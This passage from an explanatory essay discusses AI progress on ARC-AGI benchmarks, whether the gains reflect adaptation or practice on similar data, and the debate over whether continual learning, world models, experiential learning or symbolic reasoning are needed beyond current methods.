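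CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, sets its 76,000 weights at random for every new puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle. A description that captures the rule tends to be shorter because it doesn't have to list every cell, and the same rule then supplies the missing answer. CompressARC solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set of puzzles, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

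Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system that evolves short programs to compress the examples it is given, without using a neural network. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of 0.0035 cents each. A variant recovered known equations in physics and biology from noisy measurements, so the approach has some use beyond colored-grid puzzles.

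These results show that a system can find an unfamiliar rule without knowing a lot about the world. But the systems do have priors. CompressARC's structure treats certain variations of a puzzle alike, and AlexNot uses hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge. Training can supply other priors. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the training puzzles and the solved examples of the test puzzles, and it matched the Tiny Recursive Model. He notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles.

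All these systems are also very narrow. The Tiny Recursive Model can fill in a grid but can't read a sentence, and none of the four comes near the leading models on ARC-AGI-2. Their results show that broad knowledge is unnecessary for a moderate score on puzzles deliberately designed not to require it. They provide no evidence either way about jobs that do depend on knowledge, such as treating an unfamiliar infection.

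### Adaptation or practice?

Scores may have risen rapidly because leading models have become much better at adapting to new problems, or because their developers trained them on so many similar puzzles that the test puzzles were no longer very new. In the second case, the developers would have produced skill at one kind of task, as Deep Blue's developers did with chess, without making the models much better at adapting.

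Chollet and colleagues found evidence of such practice even before Astra. ARC Prize presents a grid to a model as rows of digits, without naming any colors. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the same colors that ARC's own displays use. The model must have learned a good deal about ARC in training. The researchers don't accuse Google of doing this on purpose, and they can't tell how much it helped. They worry that private puzzles no longer prevent overfitting, which is learning the details of the training examples at the expense of the general pattern. A model that can adapt a little beyond what it knows may succeed on private puzzles because the public ones were similar enough.

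More broadly, they conclude that the models of 2025 reasoned reliably only where pretraining had covered the subject and a program could check the answers. One of their examples is a harness from the company Poetiq that made Gemini 3 Pro propose, test and revise solutions. This raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, without teaching it any new facts. But they think such loops work only if the underlying model already knows enough about the field. They say people are not bound to their knowledge in this way, though they assert this contrast more than they demonstrate it. CompressARC complicates it, because it solved a fifth of the evaluation puzzles with almost no knowledge. The claim that reasoning is bound to knowledge seems to hold for language models but may not hold for machines in general.

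The best evidence that a model practiced for ARC-AGI-3 comes from an independent test of Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that this was the first model Anthropic developed after the format became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning.

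Practice can't explain all of these results. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with no change to its weights, so some of its earlier failures came from the harness. Models may have coped with a new format better than the very low scores of March 2026 suggested. OpenAI also points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. However, OpenAI chose this single example, and players had written a great deal about the original game. Astra's results on ARC Prize's unpublished games are stronger evidence, because memorizing solutions to other games would not have let it play these more efficiently than most people.

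The two explanations are also less opposed than they seem. The regression networks of Raventós and colleagues were trained on thousands of linear problems and learned a method that solved new ones, but networks trained on lines and waves could not handle sums of the two. Training on many puzzle games could likewise have given Astra a general method for puzzle games. Astra would then adapt to any game in that family, but nobody would know which games the family includes. This reading fits both Astra's scores and Opus 5's trouble with unfamiliar combinations, though Ning's results do not cover Astra.

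In terms of Chollet's formula, ARC-AGI-3 measures experience well because it counts every action, but it can't measure priors because only the companies know what their models practiced on. Astra's use of fewer actions than people therefore doesn't yet show that it is more intelligent by his definition. Supporters attribute the progress to reasoning and to the record a model keeps during a game, while skeptics attribute it to practice, but neither group attributes it to a larger store of facts.

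### The argument over whether AGI has arrived

When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that Astra was AGI or close to it, its announcement prominently featured the 99.9% score. ARC Prize, which runs the test, was more careful. It called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. TNW was blunter, writing that "the scaffolding outperformed the reasoning dial outright" in reference to Astra's success with reasoning effort set to none.

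The sides are partly using different definitions of AGI. ARC Prize's definition requires a system to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. Astra learned these games that efficiently, but a few kinds of game are a small sample of the skills humans can learn. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and success at puzzles is only indirect evidence of that. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. The 99.9% score therefore doesn't establish the claim under either definition. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models were general from the start, so he would say no such score was needed.

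In December 2024, ARC Prize proposed a different criterion, writing that AGI will be here when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible". ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 showed that such tasks could still be created, but models mastered ARC-AGI-3's games within about six months. For its next tests, ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Neither is easy for regular people. If ARC Prize can find no other tasks that the leading models fail, its own criterion will begin to favor OpenAI. But it would first have to test things that ordinary people manage over months, such as learning a new job, and not just games that a person can finish in a few minutes.

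## What might general intelligence need besides knowledge?

A new employee usually keeps getting better at her job for months. She remembers corrections, tries things out, and learns what causes what, all with fairly little practice. A model with frozen weights can't improve in the same way, however many facts it starts with. Researchers disagree about whether AI needs new ways of learning or can achieve the same results with current methods.

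### Continual learning

The simplest way to let a deployed model keep learning would be to go on training it. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model works like this:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Consider a model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for the input (x₁, x₂). Both weights are 1, so it correctly gives 2 for (1, 1), which we will call fact A. A developer now wants to teach it fact B, that (1, 0) should give 3. The model gives 1, so training raises w₁ to 3. The model now gets B right, but it gives 4 for (1, 1), so it has lost fact A. It could represent both facts with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, but training on B alone does not find those weights because it responds only to the error on B.

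Each training step on B changes the answer to A by:

change in answer to A = η × (error on B) × (x_A · x_B)

Here η is the step size, and the error is the correct answer minus the model's answer. The last term multiplies the two inputs entry by entry and adds the results, so it measures how much they overlap. Large networks behave similarly, except that the overlap depends on how much two answers rely on the same weights. If they share no weights, learning one cannot damage the other. But shared weights also let learning about one thing improve answers about another. A network that kept every fact in separate weights would forget nothing, but it would generalize about as poorly as Chollet's lookup table. Continual learning therefore has to protect old knowledge while still letting it share weights with new knowledge.

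Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the human brain divides this work between two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes gradually. AI developers usually mix old training examples with the new ones instead. In the two-weight model, training on A and B together would find weights that satisfy both. But retraining on old examples is expensive for a model trained on trillions of words. Companies also have a safety reason to freeze the weights, since users could otherwise teach a model to be racist.

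Patel (2025) argued in a widely read piece that continual learning is essential. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, and rated their work at about five out of ten. He still hired people because they noticed small things and improved. A model could pick up his taste during a session but lost that understanding when the session ended. Patel doubted that written notes could replace it, arguing that nobody could learn the saxophone by reading notes on earlier students' mistakes, however carefully written. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people do.

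Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed in November 2025. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that a human being is not an AGI by the usual definition, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He imagines a superintelligent system as something like a very able 15-year-old who knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

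Researchers at Anthropic were more optimistic. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By February 2026 Amodei was arguing that AI might not need continual learning. He told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that broad training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. A model can read a million tokens in its context, which would take a person days or weeks to read. In his view, making contexts longer is an engineering problem, and models do badly with long inputs partly because developers train them on shorter ones.

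Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer may take months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code already records most of what an engineer needs to know, while a video editor's understanding of an audience isn't written down in the same way.

Context length is also a problem. If an employee reads and writes 30,000 tokens each working day, six months of work comes to nearly four million tokens, about twice the longest context that Transformer describes. The low scores on CL-bench also suggest that models often misuse information that does fit. *When Memories Get Good* expects steady improvement. It says that newer models are less likely than older ones to bring up stored notes where they are irrelevant, and that notes plus long contexts could become a useful form of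 continual learning over 2026 and 2027.

Researchers have also made progress on changing the weights themselves. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) treats a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. Its Hope architecture has memory blocks that update at different speeds, so fast blocks can hold recent information while slow ones preserve older knowledge.

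The sleep method of Behrouz and colleagues adds a schedule for moving information from the fast blocks to the slow ones. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model first stops taking input and activates small groups of unused weights. It trains them to reproduce what its short-term memory holds, then clears that memory. Storing new facts in fresh weights does less damage to the old ones. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model generates examples that mix knowledge from different fields, filters them, and trains on the best. When it learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another, its performance on the earlier languages hardly fell, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting. These are the developers' own results, and their mathematics tests used a fairly small model with 8 billion weights.

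Synapse, another method, was developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology to update a model's knowledge of events. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup. One language model wrote news articles and questions about the scenarios, and the model being updated trained on them. With Synapse, Google's Gemma 3 model answered 79.07% of questions correctly, compared with 53.73% with one of the best alternative methods. The advantage was greatest on questions that linked several events. But updated models sometimes got exact numbers wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and ordinary retrieval worked better for those. The researchers have not tried the method on a continuing stream of real news.

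Some models can edit their own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight model that changed some of its weights without training. Its best edit raised its score on unfamiliar mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Continual learning requires gains to build on one another, but these did not, because each session began with the original weights.

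None of these results is the satisfying solution that Douglas predicted for 2026. In December 2025, Patel expected companies to release something called continual learning within a year, but thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years. To test whether continual learning is needed, researchers could give two copies of a model the same office job for six months. Both could keep notes and use long contexts, but only one could update its weights. If the frozen copy improved as much as the other copy and a human newcomer, changing the weights would be unnecessary for that job. If the frozen copy stopped improving after a few weeks while the other two continued, the result would strongly support Patel's view.

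### Learning from one's own actions

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton think a model that learns only from other people's writing, and never tries anything itself, would be seriously limited. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they argue that AI should learn mainly from long streams of its own actions and their consequences. Rewards would come from measurable results, such as a student's exam marks or a patient's heart rate, as well as from human judgments of its answers. They say a system limited to human records will tend to inherit human errors. A model trained on the ideas of a thousand years ago, for example, would probably explain physical events in religious terms, and only experiments could correct it.

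Text usually describes the results of other people's actions, and writers leave out most of their failed attempts. A learner that can act can choose the actions that would teach it the most and find its mistakes in the results. A cook can read that a sauce burns easily, for example, but she learns how quickly it burns on her own stove by cooking it.

Such a learner needs a way to tell which actions helped. In the reasoning training that DeepSeek gave R1-Zero, the model wrote a full solution before a program rewarded it. If a task takes days, a single reward at the end gives very little information about the thousands of steps before it. A value function addresses this by estimating how well things are going along the way. One method of learning it is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s:

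V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, s′ is the next situation, and r is any reward received between them. The learning rate α sets how much the estimate changes, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a chess player thinks she has a 60% chance of winning, makes a move, and loses a piece, which lowers her estimate to 20%. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, she lowers her estimate for the earlier position from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.60) = 0.56, without waiting for the game to end.

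Sutskever thinks emotions help provide people's value function. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage removed his emotions. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This is one secondhand case, and Sutskever also told Patel that anything AI can do with a value function, it could do without one, only more slowly. A value function may therefore help AI learn faster without being a separate requirement for general intelligence.

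The best argument that AI needs no further change here is that models already learn from their own attempts during reasoning training. It remains unclear how far this learning extends beyond the training tasks and whether it can continue after deployment. Sutskever doubts that it extends far. He compares current models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but is likely to have a worse career than a student who did well after 100 hours. He also suspects that companies choose training tasks with public tests in mind, which would help explain why models score so well on those tests but still make simple mistakes in ordinary work.

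Amodei expects more varied practice to solve this, as more varied text did before. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it did not generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, did much better and could even continue a list of house sizes and prices by rough linear regression, although it had never encountered that list. Amodei told Patel that reasoning training began with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and is now spreading to many other tasks. Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments support the idea that variety can produce a general method, but they tested only one family of problems.

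Developers could test Amodei's expectation by training a model on hundreds of kinds of work but leaving out one, such as negotiating with suppliers. If adding the other kinds steadily improved performance on the missing one, practice before deployment might be enough. If each new kind needed its own training tasks, Silver and Sutton would have a stronger case for systems that keep learning on the job.

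### Models of cause and effect

Acting also helps to separate causes from coincidences. Suppose a hospital wants to know from its records whether an antibiotic works. In this invented example, doctors give it mostly to severely ill patients:

| Illness | Patients given the drug | Recovered | Patients not given it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 50% | 20 | 30% |
| Mild | 20 | 90% | 80 | 80% |
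| All | 100 | 58% | 100 | 70% |

Overall, patients who received the drug did worse, but only because they were sicker to begin with. If the doctors gave it to all 200 patients, 70% would recover, and if they gave it to nobody, 55% would. A statistician can correct for severity if the records include it, but otherwise more records of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

A world model predicts what will happen after an action, which is more useful for planning than knowing what usually occurs together. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models lack an adequate one. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network E, called an encoder, turns the current camera image x into a list of numbers that summarizes it. A second network P takes this summary and an action a, then predicts the summary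 of a later image y. Training reduces the difference between the prediction and the actual summary:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

A system that predicts every pixel has to predict how each leaf on a tree will move. JEPA can omit the leaves from its summary and keep the position of the car in front of them. The designers have to prevent the encoder from giving every image the same summary, because the error would then be zero even though the encoder had learned nothing.

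Meta used this approach in V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system trained on more than a million hours of internet video. A version for robots then trained on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. To move a cup, the program compares its summary of the current image with its summary of a picture showing the cup in its new place. It tries many sequences of actions in its world model, chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out the first action, and plans again. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that the robot could move objects it had not seen before. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up and placing such objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

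This shows that a learned world model can guide actions, at least in short tasks. But V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a century of video before the robot training started, so the result doesn't show that a world model can replace a large store of experience. The small amount of robot data it needed supports Amodei's view that broad training reduces the data needed for later learning. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend world models to more abstract questions, such as what would happen if a company entered a new market.

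Language models may already contain world models. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or explaining the rules. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match. But a network can perform well with a poor world model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the map implied by its routes contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

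Both networks were small and learned from a single kind of data, so neither result settles what current language models contain. Language models can also learn causal knowledge directly from text, such as a medical textbook's explanation of why doctors give some drugs mainly to sicker patients. The program that GPT-6 Astra wrote for ARC Prize's maze game also counts as a causal model, although Astra wrote it during the game.

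Researchers could adapt the street-closure test for larger models. They could describe a complicated system, such as a factory, change one of its rules, and ask the model to predict the results of many actions. An AI with a good causal model of the system should change only the predictions that depend on the rule. If language models matched JEPA-based systems on this test in unfamiliar settings, they would not need a separate architecture for cause and effect.

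### Learning from less practice

Driving is a common example of how efficiently people learn. Florida requires learners to complete 50 hours of supervised practice, which is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. One driver who learned there wrote in Transformer that she passed her test and has driven for more than 14 years without an accident. Waymo's self-driving taxis have covered billions of miles in simulation and more than 200 million on real roads. The road mileage alone is more than 130,000 times the learner's 1,500 miles.

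That ratio overstates the difference in learning ability. Waymo's total includes miles its cars drove after they were good enough to carry passengers, and nobody knows the minimum they needed. A teenager also starts with 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what people will do, or about 82,000 hours at 14 waking hours a day. Driving 200 million miles at the same average speed takes about 6.7 million hours. That is about 80 times as much experience as the teenager has, although very few of the teenager's hours involved a car.

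Evolution also gave people a head start. Sutskever thinks it may account for much of their skill at vision and movement, and he remembers that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive. But he doubts that it can explain how well people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people may have a better learning method. Their skill at mathematics is some evidence for this, but it could draw on much older abilities, such as language and a sense of space. Sutskever also says that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

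Language models show a large gap too. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million over 20 years. DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as much if a token averages three-quarters of a word. Amodei accepts that this is a real puzzle but suspects it doesn't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a lifetime's learning, because a model starts with random weights while a baby starts with a highly organized brain. He argues that once pretraining has supplied the equivalent of that organization, a model can learn quickly from its context.

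Patel finds this hard to reconcile with how much companies spend on teaching models to use particular programs, such as Slack. Models that learned quickly from context could pick these up as they worked. His essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes the same point about robotics. With very little practice, a person can learn to do useful work by operating today's robots remotely. The hardware is therefore good enough for such tasks, and the main thing missing is a system that learns to control it as quickly as a person does. Without one, robotics companies collect recordings from many homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

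In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the difference is a matter of degree. He suggested that people improve at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Current AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but both are improving. A model that learns slowly can also be economical, because a company can train it at great expense and then run millions of copies. Greenblatt therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best humans.

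This strategy needs a lot of data or a good simulator. It could work for driving but would help much less with the first hundred patients who have a new disease. To measure the gap between people and AI systems fairly, researchers could invent a vehicle with unfamiliar controls and give both the same 50 hours in a simulator. Success at ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging for AI, but its games take only minutes. If a model with ordinary training matched people over 50 hours on each of several such inventions, the argument that AI needs a new learning method would look much weaker.

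### Explicit symbolic reasoning

Marcus argues that people learn quickly partly because they can state rules with variables, which apply to things they have never encountered. The equation f = ma gives the force on any object from its mass and acceleration, even if nobody has ever tried those values. He reports that seven-month-old infants can learn an abstract, language-like pattern from two minutes of examples. He considered deep learning a powerful tool but not the only one needed, and in 2018 he proposed combining it with symbolic programs, because deep learning is good at perception and symbolic programs are good at inference.

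Marcus still held this view in an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society. According to R&D World, he argued that the mind has several parts that work in different ways, and gave as his favorite example of AI AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the positions of atoms in a molecule. AlphaFold 3 is an excellent scientific tool, but Marcus praises it for being so specialized. That makes it better evidence for building narrow systems than for pursuing general intelligence through hybrids.

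Google DeepMind's AlphaProof tests his proposal more directly. It combines a language model with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. The language model suggests steps, a search program explores combinations of them, and Lean rejects any that do not follow. Each proof that Lean accepts becomes training data, so the system also learns from its own actions. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total.

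A year later, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, without a formal proof checker. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. The problems change each year, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the result is strong evidence that a model can reason well about difficult mathematics without a separate symbolic system.

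Marcus could reply that mathematical contests are a favorable case because practice material is plentiful and the proofs are short enough for people to check. A formal checker also guarantees that each step follows, which no score can do. That guarantee is valuable for a long proof or for software that controls an aircraft. Many language models can write and run programs, which makes them hybrids of a kind. However, these models control when they use symbols, whereas Marcus proposed that engineers build a symbolic component into their reasoning.

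A more decisive experiment would give the same model increasingly long problems, with and without tools that execute code or check logic. If accuracy without the tools fell sharply as the problems got longer, and more training did not help, explicit symbolic reasoning would be necessary for those problems, at least as an external tool. But people might do no better, since they also need paper or a computer for long calculations.

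### Could present methods be enough?

Amodei has thought since 2017 that clever new methods matter less than a few basic factors. He lists computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, training time, a training goal that developers can keep scaling up, and two technical conditions that keep training stable. On this view, developers don't have to build continual learning or world models separately, because training will produce whatever the tasks require. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI similarly wrote on his blog, according to Transformer, that scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free".

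Considerable evidence supports this position, including the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026. Amodei told Patel that models' scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in little more than a year. He also said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote code themselves. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in 2026 that he considered himself "70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI, though he expected it to remain uneven.

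But progress on tests does not show how far the same methods can go. Amodei says scores in reasoning training rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. If every tenfold increase in training added 10 points, going from 60% to 90% would take a thousand times as much training. Sutskever thinks even a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform what models can do. Patel pointed to a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but completed about 20% less. That study used older models, and Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. He put the overall speedup from coding models at 15% to 20% in early 2026, up from about 5% six months earlier.

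Amodei is least certain about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental discovery. He says models already apply a good deal of what they learn from checkable tasks to this kind of work, and he gives a 90% chance that his "country of geniuses" will exist within ten years. Amodei, Sutskever and LeCun all have a stake in this argument, since Amodei's company sells language models and the other two have founded companies that depend on finding something better.

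Even if Amodei is right, more facts may not be enough. His list includes computing power and training goals as well as data, and the systems he describes also rely on reasoning training, tools and long contexts. He disagrees with Patel and Sutskever about whether AI needs another process beyond these, but all three think it needs more than a larger store of knowledge.

Present methods might also succeed indirectly, by helping to invent what is missing. One of the writers of the forecast *AI 2027* replied to Patel that once AI can do the work of the best programmers, research will speed up and continual learning will arrive soon after. In an early sign of AI doing such work, the Rio Times reports that in November 2026 GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. If a model like Astra invented a working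 form of continual learning, today's methods would have been enough to reach general intelligence, but Patel would still have been right that it needs continual learning.

To test the more direct claim, developers could scale up training without changing the method and give each new model unfamiliar jobs that last a month. If Amodei is right, larger models will keep improving throughout the month and come closer to how people do. If they instead start at a higher level but stop improving after the first few days, scale would be adding skill but not the ability to learn a job.
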